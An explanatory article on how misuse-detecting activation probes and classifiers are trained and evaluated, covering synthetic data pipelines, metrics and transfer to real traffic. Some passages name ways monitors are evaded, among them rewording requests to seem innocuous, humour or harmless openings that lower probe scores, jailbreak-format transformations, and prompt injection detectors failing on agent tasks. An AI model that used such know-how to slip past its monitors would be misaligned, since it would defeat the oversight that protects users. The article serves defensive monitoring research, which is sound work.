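# Training data for misuse probes: synthetic, off-policy and on-policy examples

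## What a misuse probe is and where its training examples come from

A misuse probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags requests or replies that serve a seriously harmful purpose, such as a cyberattack or the development of a biological weapon. Developers run probes alongside the model they protect (the guarded model) because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for monitoring, and the work contributed to probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. Anthropic expanded its probes after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. OpenAI uses probes as a first screen on the behaviour of its AI agents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised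 Actions*.

A probe learns from labelled examples, and real examples of serious misuse are rare, so developers make up most of the training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) describes this data as "almost always synthetic", because labelled conversations are hardest to find for the things a developer wants to catch. How well a probe trained on invented text works on real users depends a good deal on where the text came from.

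### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token at each one. A token's vector carries information about both the token and the text before it, so it can reflect what a passage is about even when no single word reveals the subject.

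The simplest probe is linear. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline as a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. For a token with activation vector x, the probe computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in x. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b, a learned constant, gives the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12.

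Training means finding values of w and b that give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where the label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the probe gives 0.88 to a harmful example, the loss is about 0.13. If it gives the same score to a harmless one, the loss is about 2.13. Confident mistakes cost far more than confident correct answers, and the training procedure adjusts the weights step by step to bring the average loss down.

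A probe scores each token, so it has to combine those scores into one score for the whole text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this: the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token's score alone, the highest average over any short run of tokens, and two weighted averages. A softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, while an attention probe learns a second set of weights to decide how much each token counts. The choice matters most when only a small part of a text is harmful. Suppose that 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 have a logit of 5 and the rest have a logit of −3. The mean is −2.84, a score of about 0.06, so the probe misses the harmful passage. The maximum is 5, a score of 0.99. But with the maximum, a single odd token is also enough to flag a harmless text, and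 the paper's best results came from the attention, softmax and mean probes. Those probes were built to detect "high-stakes" conversations, a broader category than misuse, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole context.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had a further problem to solve. Their probe, built at Anthropic, has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, yet their labels cover the whole exchange, meaning the user's prompt together with the reply. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless words and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary cross-entropy at every token pushes the score for that shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. They made two changes:

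- They averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one stray token could not raise an alarm.
- They weighted each token's loss towards the places where the probe saw the most harm. An opening that the probe rates harmless then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

On about 7,000 red-team transcripts (conversations in which testers try to get harmful help from a model), the probe with both changes let through the fewest attacks and the probe with neither let through the most.

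### Why run a probe beside a text classifier

The alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation as text and judges it. Such classifiers are often more accurate, but they need far more computation because the second model has to process every token from scratch. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed while answering, and adds only a multiplication and a sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377 thousand operations per token. A pass through a model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. Their figure for the probe assumes 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers of 5,376, which would raise the probe's total to about 667 thousand operations and lower the ratio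 to about 12,000.

Because a probe takes little compute, a developer can run it on all traffic and send only the suspicious part to a classifier that takes more. In a month-long trial on production traffic (real users' messages to a deployed model and its answers), the probe of Cunningham and colleagues escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second stage averaged its own score with the probe's, because probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring* had earlier reported the same pattern of uncorrelated errors. However, Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

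### The training pipeline

The developer starts with a text, either a prompt alone or a whole exchange, and replays it, which means running it through the guarded model to collect the activations. The model writes nothing new during replay, so the text can come from any source. The developer keeps the vectors from one or more layers. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model, McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by testing the candidates against each other, and Cunningham and colleagues use all the layers together.

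The vectors are awkward to store. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces about 16 megabytes for a 1,000-token exchange, and all 80 layers produce 1.3 gigabytes. McKenzie and colleagues stored about 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. Cunningham and colleagues recomputed the activations during training instead of storing them, because moving them in and out of memory took longer than recomputing them.

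Each text also needs a label. For synthetic examples, the developer often chooses the label first, then asks a language model for a harmful or harmless text to match. A person or a model has to read real conversations to label them. Fitting the probe is then quick and changes only w and b, not the guarded model. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single graphics processor once they had the activations. Finally, the developer chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts, using examples that were not used to fit the probe.

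### Who wrote it, which model read it, who labelled it

Descriptions of training data often don't distinguish between where the text came from, which model read it and who labelled it. McKenzie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write and label the training texts, and Llama-3.3-70B to read them. They discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues also began with synthetic text. Claude Sonnet 4 read it, and a text classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model graded how harmful each exchange was. In the Gemini study, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read them.

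The reader is normally the guarded model itself, because the weights in w only make sense for the activations they were fitted to. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe for harmful requests, fitted on a base model, ranked requests about equally well on two models derived from it, even though the relevant direction among the activations had turned by up to 35 degrees. This result doesn't justify moving a probe between unrelated models.

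A probe can only learn its labeller's idea of harm. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both their training and test data, and they acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one. They found substantial agreement with human annotators, which reduces this concern.

Most of the terms in this field describe who wrote the text, which is the first question. A synthetic example is a prompt or exchange that a language model wrote to train or test a classifier. An off-policy reply is one that a person or a model other than the guarded model wrote. An on-policy reply is one that the developer sampled from the guarded model. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A language model's actions are the words it writes.

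| Kind of data | Who wrote it | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic example | A language model, on the developer's instructions | A model invents a user who has forgotten the password to their own router, and a reply |
| Off-policy reply | A person or another model | A volunteer on a support forum answers the router question, and the guarded model reads the answer in replay |
| On-policy reply | The guarded model | The developer puts the router question to the guarded model and keeps what it writes |
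| Production traffic | A real user, then the deployed model | A customer asks the deployed assistant about the router, and the log keeps both sides |

The rows overlap. When another model invents a whole exchange, the exchange is synthetic and its reply is off-policy. A reply in production traffic is on-policy for the model that gave it, but off-policy for the model that later replaces it. Replay causes the most confusion. The guarded model processes every training text, so all the activations come from that model, but a reply by another writer is still off-policy.

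The distinction between on-policy and off-policy examples also applies only to replies. A probe that reads only prompts, like the ones in the Gemini study, is never used on the guarded model's writing, so its developer has to choose between invented prompts and real ones. Some papers use the terms more loosely. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) calls a collection of emails "off-policy" in a spam experiment, although an email that a probe merely sorts has no on-policy counterpart. A probe that is meant to judge replies can end up relying on the prompt instead. Checkervarty built most of the test for harmful replies from pairs in which the same prompt has a harmful and a harmless answer, so that a probe which had only learned to recognise the topic would do no better than chance on them.

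### Counting mistakes

A probe's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless examples it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful examples it misses. For example, a probe might give four harmful examples scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If it flags every score above a threshold of 0.5, it misses one of the four harmful examples, an FNR of 25%, and flags one of the five harmless ones, an FPR of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to 0% but raises the FNR to 50%.

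Developers set the threshold according to which mistake they judge to be worse. For the cyber classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" than on earlier models, which blocks more harmless requests but misses fewer dangerous ones. A large volume of harmless traffic is a reason to flag less. If a service handles a million harmless exchanges and a hundred harmful ones, an FPR of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms, so even if the probe catches every harmful exchange, about 99 of every 100 flags are wrong.

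AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The nine examples above form 20 harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful example scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Researchers like AUROC because they can compare probes without agreeing on a threshold, but a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful examples at a low FPR. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets, yet the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

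A high AUROC also gives little protection against distribution shift, a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose that on a new kind of traffic every score in the example moves halfway towards 1. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.85, but all five harmless examples are now above the threshold of 0.5 and the FPR is 100%. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a similar failure. It set a threshold on standard collections of harmful and harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to 70 harmful requests and 70 harmless ones on the same topics. For a Llama model, the probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

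Distribution shift can also damage the ranking if the probe has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the harm itself. On an independent set of prompts, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* lost much of their advantage over simple word-matching and flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper recommends recalibrating a probe and measuring its FPR on one's own data, which a developer can do only with some of the real traffic.

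## How synthetic harmful prompts are written, and how well they transfer

The simplest way to get synthetic prompts is to ask a language model for a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues first tried this with GPT-4o and found that the samples relied too much on particular words. A probe can sort such samples by vocabulary alone, which fails once real users phrase things differently. Developers therefore give the model more context. Anthropic lists what is forbidden and what is permitted, then generates prompts from each entry. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent a situation before writing what a user might type.

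### Anthropic's constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline they built at Anthropic to train text classifiers that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper points out that the same labelled data can train linear probes, and other Anthropic researchers have used it that way.

The pipeline starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. The published example deals with chemical weapons. Its restricted half covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, along with ways round the controls on buying them. The permitted half has three groups:

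- harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking or of batteries
- harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as writing a phishing scam
- harmless requests on other subjects, such as gardening advice

Phishing counts as permitted here because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. A classifier that also fired on phishing would be harder to calibrate, and its alarms would be harder to interpret. Some permitted entries are deliberately worded like restricted ones. "Purification of natural gas" and scaling up agricultural production are both on the permitted list, so a word like "purification" isn't enough to determine the label.

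A language model then writes queries for every category. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, one trained to assist but not to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of the harmful examples. The same model also writes replies for classifiers that read whole exchanges. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, so a second model finds and removes refusals. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial, since a refusal left among the harmful examples gives the classifier mislabeled training data.

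Next, software or a language model transforms each example while keeping its meaning. It can translate the text, paraphrase it, change the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), or recast it in the format of a known jailbreak, a prompting trick that gets round a model's refusals. Transformations can also be combined, so one request yields many training examples that look different but share a label. This variety makes it harder for a classifier to rely on surface features. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, more training data and more kinds of transformation both generally improved detection.

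The original label still applies to a transformed prompt only if the request is the same. For their test prompts, Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model answer both the original and the transformed version, and they discarded the transformed version if the answers didn't overlap enough.

They also had a model invent new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones, from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden query. This data helped the first set of classifiers, but the team didn't use such data to train a later set because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the restricted categories, which made the labels noisy. They advise checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

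Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the prompts generated from the permitted half of the constitution, but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the permitted-content prompts improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Harmless examples help because when a classifier separates harmful from harmless requests more cleanly, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without flagging more harmless requests. Leaving out any one of the three groups also reduced performance, most clearly for the classifier that reads replies.

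With the finished classifiers, the model blocked 95% of a varied set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on production traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry, and larger classifiers did make fewer such mistakes. The constitution may also have contributed, since most of the chemistry it permits is at household or high-school level.

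### Situations first, queries second

McKenzie and colleagues' probes are meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which what the model says or does could have serious consequences. These conversations don't necessarily involve misuse. For example, a parent might ask what to do about a child who has swallowed medicine. The probe results are still useful here because they show in detail how a probe trained on synthetic text performs on real text.

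GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. For each pair it was given a subject, a type of user and a type of impact. In one pair, the subject was the environment, the users were teachers and students, and the impact was permanent harm. The high-stakes situation was about a class that finds dead fish on a beach and traces them to a chemical plant's illegal waste, and the low-stakes one was about a school composting project in which pupils were losing interest. GPT-4o was told to make the situations similar in length, so that length would not reveal which were high-stakes.

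GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation in a specified tone, length, language and style, keeping the two messages as alike as the situations allowed. For the pair above, the tone was "vulnerable". In one message, the writer pleads for help gathering evidence before the damage becomes irreversible. In the other, an anxious teacher wants to revive the composting project. Both writers sound worried, so worry alone doesn't predict the label.

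The finished set had about 8,000 messages of roughly 20 to 200 words in English, French, German and Hindi, and took about three hours to generate. Within this synthetic set, probes trained on one language, tone, length or style did well on the others.

### Filtering out ambiguity and telltale words

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o score every message from 1 to 10 for how high the stakes were, and again for how confident it was in that judgement. They discarded messages with a stakes score between 4 and 7 or a confidence score below 8.

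The third filter dealt with single-word cues, which could let a probe label the data by learning only vocabulary. The team trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order, and it labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. Words such as "crisis", "safety" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" pointed to low stakes. The team removed the messages that the classifier labelled most confidently.

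Some of the cues still affected the finished probe. When the researchers tested it by hand, it flagged a message from someone who had gone out through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but rated the same message as low-stakes without the word "emergency". A phrase like "minor wound" could lower the score even when the situation was serious. Still, the probe did much better on the test collections than a word-statistics classifier trained on the same synthetic data, so it had learned much more than a list of words.

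The ambiguity filters give the probe clean labels, but they also keep it from training on borderline prompts, which real users often send.

### Probes against dedicated classifiers

The most direct test of synthetic prompts for misuse probes is in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether low-compute monitors that reuse the guarded model's activations could match separate text classifiers. They trained both on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts from an early version of the constitution pipeline. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. The monitors processed only the prompts, not the replies.

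About 4,000 of the harmful test examples were dangerous biology questions that the team had altered, using some transformations that appeared in training and some that did not. The other 2,500 were prompts that human red-teamers had written while attacking Anthropic's earlier classifiers and that had led the model to give a harmful answer. The harmless examples included OR-Bench, a collection of acceptable requests that look harmful, so false alarms were more common than they would be on ordinary traffic.

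The researchers compared three probes:

- **Mean probe.** It averages the activations over all tokens and scores the average, which dilutes a short harmful passage.
- **Moving-average probe.** It trains in the same way, but in use it scores each token separately and keeps a running average, E_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·E_(t−1), where s_t is the score of the current token. The highest value that E reaches is the score for the prompt. One token with a score of 1 among zeros gives 0.5, while four in a row give 0.94, so a short harmful passage stands out and a single stray token counts for less.
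- **Suffix probe.** It adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the last token. The guarded model has to process the extra text, which adds to the cost.

Ordinary AUROC weighs all false positive rates equally, so the range from 0.1% to 10%, where a usable monitor has to operate, makes up less than a tenth of the total. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used log-space AUROC. It is the area under the curve of the true positive rate (TPR, the share of harmful examples caught) when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the FPR:

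A = ∫ TPR d(log₁₀ FPR), from FPR = 0.001 to FPR = 0.1

On this scale the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%. Dividing A by the width of the range, which is 2, gives the average share of harmful examples caught. If a probe catches 40% of them at an FPR of 0.1%, 60% at 1% and 80% at 10%, with straight lines between these points, the average is 0.6. Random guessing would score about 0.02, so these values are not comparable with ordinary AUROC.

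The dedicated classifiers were smaller models from the same family as the guarded model, and needed between 0.6% and 25% of its computation.

| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection compared with dedicated classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest classifier (0.6%) |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
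| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Guarded model with its final layer retrained | 4.25% | About level with the 25% classifier |

The compute figures for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of the model confidential, but the ranking does not depend on them. The mean and moving-average probes were trained in the same way on the same prompts, so the large gap between them comes from how they combine tokens at inference. Training data is therefore not always the cause of poor results on long prompts.

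The experiment also showed that results on synthetic data can be misleading. Models with only their last layers retrained had a much higher loss on the synthetic data than fully trained models that did equally well on the test. Their loss was similar to that of much smaller classifiers, which were far worse at detection. The paper suggests that the partly retrained models generalise better because they build on a larger model. A developer who chose between monitors using only held-out synthetic prompts could easily pick the wrong one.

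Cunningham, Peng and colleagues stress that nobody in the study attacked the probes, since the red-teamers were targeting other models with other safeguards and did not know about these monitors. A person who could see which prompts a probe blocked would adapt, and probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers because they sit inside the model under attack. The selection of the 2,500 prompts may also make the monitors look better than they are. The study used Anthropic's output classifier to identify harmful answers, so the set leaves out any attack that this classifier missed.

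Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later addressed part of this problem. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking their systems. The final system combined a probe with a text classifier, and no attack on it produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. The red-teamers tested the combination, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work alone.

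### From invented messages to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six existing collections:

- Anthropic HH-RLHF, conversations between people and a language model, many with harmful requests
- Aya Redteaming, short prompts in several languages that people wrote to provoke harmful answers
- MT Samples, medical reports
- MTS-Dialog, conversations between doctors and patients
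- Mental Health, posts from social media
- ToolACE, conversations in which a model uses software tools

Five of the six contain human writing. ToolACE is itself synthetic, but it looks nothing like the training data.

The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages, but their mean across the six collections was 0.916, with 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. On Aya Redteaming they beat every text classifier except the largest, but on Mental Health they lost to nearly all of them. Aya Redteaming and Mental Health are the cleanest test, because the team used samples from the other four collections while developing its methods.

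The loss at strict thresholds is larger than the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 suggests. On the same tests, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, well behind Llama-3.3-70B with a suitable prompt. The probes' detection at this threshold was low on every collection except MT Samples. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probes as a first filter with an FPR of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more. That would send at least a fifth of harmless conversations to a second monitor, whereas Anthropic's later probe escalated 5.5% of traffic.

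The test was also easier than real use because the team removed ambiguous conversations from the six collections and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. Part of the error probably comes from the labels, though. Two human annotators agreed only 58% of the time on Aya Redteaming, compared with 80% on HH-RLHF, and ambiguity in the concept limits how well a probe can match the labels.

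The gap seems to come mostly from the synthetic data rather than from the limits of probes. Checkervarty trained the same kind of probe on examples from the test collections, including four of McKenzie and colleagues' six, and reached an AUROC of about 0.98. The activations therefore contain most of the information a probe needs, but probes trained on synthetic examples don't learn to use it. McKenzie and colleagues' own probes improved markedly when they added a few real examples to the training set.

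Language accounts for little of the gap. In a student project from January 2026, Wiryadi translated the test collections into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data, and ran probes of the same design without retraining them. The mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on one model and from 0.897 to 0.887 on another.

Detection can get far worse when the kind of task changes. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. One existing detector monitors a set of the model's attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other), chosen using synthetic text from GPT-4. It averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on a collection of single-turn prompts, but only 0.57, close to chance, on AgentDojo, where models work as agents with tools. A second detector,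 fitted to the same synthetic data, scored only 0.05 higher on AgentDojo. Neither is an activation probe of the kind described so far, but both also depend on synthetic examples.

### What invented prompts lack

McKenzie and colleagues measured how far each collection was from their training data. They compared average length, vocabulary and perplexity. For vocabulary they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the 5,000 most frequent tokens:

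D = Σ P_test(w) · log[P_test(w) / P_train(w)]

Here P_test(w) and P_train(w) are the fractions of the test and training texts made up of the token w. With natural logarithms, a token that makes up 2% of the test text and 1% of the training text adds about 0.014 to the divergence. Two texts with identical token frequencies have a divergence of 0. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model, here Llama-3.3-70B, to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

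| Text | Mean length in tokens | Vocabulary divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic messages | 99 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 276 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| Aya Redteaming | 23 | 0.82 | 14.98 |
| MT Samples | 785 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
| MTS-Dialog | 328 | 2.50 | 6.03 |
| Mental Health | 170 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
| ToolACE | 804 | 2.11 | 7.05 |

The synthetic messages are all single turns of moderate length. The test texts range from about two dozen tokens to about eight times the synthetic average, and half of the test collections contain conversations with several turns. Some test collections have higher perplexity than the synthetic messages, and others have lower. Distance in vocabulary does not predict how well a probe will do. Aya Redteaming is the closest to the training data by that measure, but the probes did better on HH-RLHF.

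The probes' mistakes give a better idea of what the synthetic data was missing. On Mental Health they raised false alarms on very short posts with no context, such as a question about a schedule. On ToolACE they missed cases where the setting made the stakes high, such as a routine-looking request for a stock price when the model was supplying live trading information to a financial company. Real users often leave out whatever they think the model already knows. Synthetic messages rarely have such gaps, because GPT-4o wrote each one from a complete situation and then had to be confident about its label, a filter that favours messages that are clear without further context.

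Many of the invented messages also didn't resemble what a person would type to a chatbot. By the team's count, only 1,377 of the 8,000 were written as prompts to a language model. The rest included third-person accounts, questions and remarks by a character in the situation. This variety may help a probe learn a general idea of high stakes, but it leaves fewer examples that resemble the messages the probe will monitor in use.

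Synthetic prompts can also differ from real misuse because some real users try to avoid detection. McKenzie and colleagues found that humour, ethical-sounding language or a harmless opening could lower the probe's score for a harmful request. Transformations can add such disguises to the training data, but only those the developer has thought of. When people attacked Sharma and colleagues' first classifiers, none of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks. The most effective strategies were rewording questions to seem innocuous and drawing out very long answers, which exploited how the contest graded results.

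## How many synthetic examples a probe needs, and of how many kinds

McKenzie and colleagues used about 8,000 synthetic examples and Anthropic about 70,000. Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needs before adding more stops helping. For two of the three concepts, probes were close to their best performance with 80 examples. For the third, 590 were sometimes too few. Most of the difference comes from whether training on one kind of conversation also improves the probe on other kinds.

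### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts and tested them on fourteen sets of conversations, 6,462 conversations in all:

- "High-stakes" is the concept from McKenzie and colleagues' study, with four of their six test collections.
- "Harmful" means that the assistant's reply could damage someone's wellbeing. The four test sets cover decisions by an AI in an institutional role, everyday moral dilemmas, dangerous requests that the assistant either answers or refuses, and real red-team attempts set against ordinary conversations.
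- "Instruction" means that the reply does what the user asked. Each of the six test sets has its own kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless question or answering the previous question again.

"Harmful" is the closest of the three to misuse, but it also includes bad personal advice, and none of its test sets is specifically about cyberattacks or weapons.

Four language models wrote the training examples: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. For each concept, each model wrote 600 examples from a general prompt, which defined the concept and gave one example, and another 600 from a detailed prompt. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, one per set, and asked for examples of one kind at a time. Checkervarty then trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these examples, half from each class, and repeated the training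 at most sample sizes with eight random draws. The main results come from probes on Gemma 3 27B. Three smaller models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, served as a check.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing from the detailed prompt, the probes on Gemma had these average AUROCs:

| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High-stakes" | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| "Harmful" | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
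| "Instruction" | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

All three probes end at about the same level, but most of the "instruction" probe's improvement comes after the first 80 examples. Results were similar with the other generators. Training on 80 examples instead of 590 lowered scores by at most 0.024 for "high-stakes" probes, at most 0.055 for "harmful" probes, and between 0.076 and 0.208 for "instruction" probes. On two of the smaller models, the "instruction" probes were still improving after 350 examples, and on the smallest they never learned the concept.

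### The half-gain size

To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each of them with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^−k)

A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples. L is the floor the curve rises from, U is the level it approaches, and k controls how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half its total gain.

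The median half-gain size was 22 examples for both "high-stakes" and "harmful", and 164 for "instruction". Suppose two curves start at 0.5, approach 0.9 and have k = 1. With a half-gain size of 22, the probe reaches 0.81 after 80 examples. With 164, it reaches only 0.63 after 80 examples and needs about 590 to reach 0.81. At k = 1, getting 90% of the gain takes nine times the half-gain size, which is about 200 examples when that size is 22 and 1,500 when it is 164.

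Checkervarty then tested which choices affect the half-gain size, using 383 curves covering every combination of concept, test set, generator, probed model and prompt, except those where the probe barely improved. The concept and test set explained 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of m. The generator, the probed model and the level of prompt detail together explained less than 10%. About half of the variance was unexplained, and some of that is noise from the random draws.

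These shares average over easy and hard concepts. Among the "instruction" curves alone, the generator explained 22–25% of the variance, about as much as the test set did. The median values of m are much more reliable than the value for any one curve, because the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves that rose at all.

### Do examples of one kind cover the others?

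"Instruction" could need more data because each kind of failure is harder to learn, or because learning one kind doesn't help with the next. Checkervarty separated these explanations by training three probes for each test set: one on examples of that set's own kind, one on examples of all kinds, and one on everything except its own kind. Three statistics summarise the results:

- R is the half-gain size with all kinds mixed together, divided by the half-gain size with the test set's own kind alone. If any kind of example works as well as any other, R is 1. If the other kinds are useless and the set has K kinds in equal numbers, only one example in K helps, so R is K.
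- G is the gain from training without the test set's own kind, as a fraction of the gain from training on everything.
- T is the AUROC of a probe that trains on one kind and then has to classify the other kinds in the same collection of examples. A developer can measure T on generated data alone, before seeing any production traffic.

Checkervarty calculated all three on generated examples and on "real" ones, which come from the same collections as the test sets. Some of these collections also contain machine-written text.

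| Concept | Examples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, all kinds | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High-stakes" (K = 4) | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| "Harmful" (K = 4) | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| "Instruction" (K = 6) | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

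Each entry is a separate median, so R doesn't exactly equal the ratio of the two half-gain sizes beside it.

A single kind of "instruction" failure is only a little harder to learn than a single kind of "harmful" reply. On generated data, "instruction" needs about 1.6 times as many examples as the other two concepts when each probe trains on one kind, but about ten times as many when the kinds are together in one training set. On a logarithmic scale, poor coverage between kinds accounts for 79% of this larger gap on generated examples and 66% of the corresponding gap on real ones.

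The number of kinds doesn't explain this by itself, because "high-stakes" and "harmful" both have four. The conversations within each concept also look very different. A medical report and a request to a tool-using agent have little in common on the surface, yet a probe trained on "high-stakes" examples of one still works on the other.

### Estimating the need in advance

Checkervarty proposes a rule for estimating R from T:

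R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The rule is linear in T. It gives 1 when T is 1, meaning the kinds cover each other perfectly, and K when T is 0.5, which is chance. For "harmful", K = 4 and T = 0.86 give 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.14 = 1.84, close to the measured 2.1. For "instruction", K = 6 and T = 0.80 give 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0, well below the measured 5.3, or 6.3 if one first takes a median for each test set. A developer who multiplied the 11 examples for a single kind by 3.0 would expect a half-gain size of 33, but the measured median was 117.

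With generated data, the rule's estimates were too low by more than a factor of two on five of thirteen test sets. This is probably because T is inflated when the training and test examples come from the same generator, since similar phrasing recurs across kinds. When Checkervarty scored the same probes on the actual test sets, T fell from 0.80 to 0.66 for "instruction" and from 0.86 to 0.73 for "harmful". With real examples throughout, the rule gave 5.1 for "instruction", compared with a measured 4.7, and was within a factor of two on twelve of fourteen test sets.

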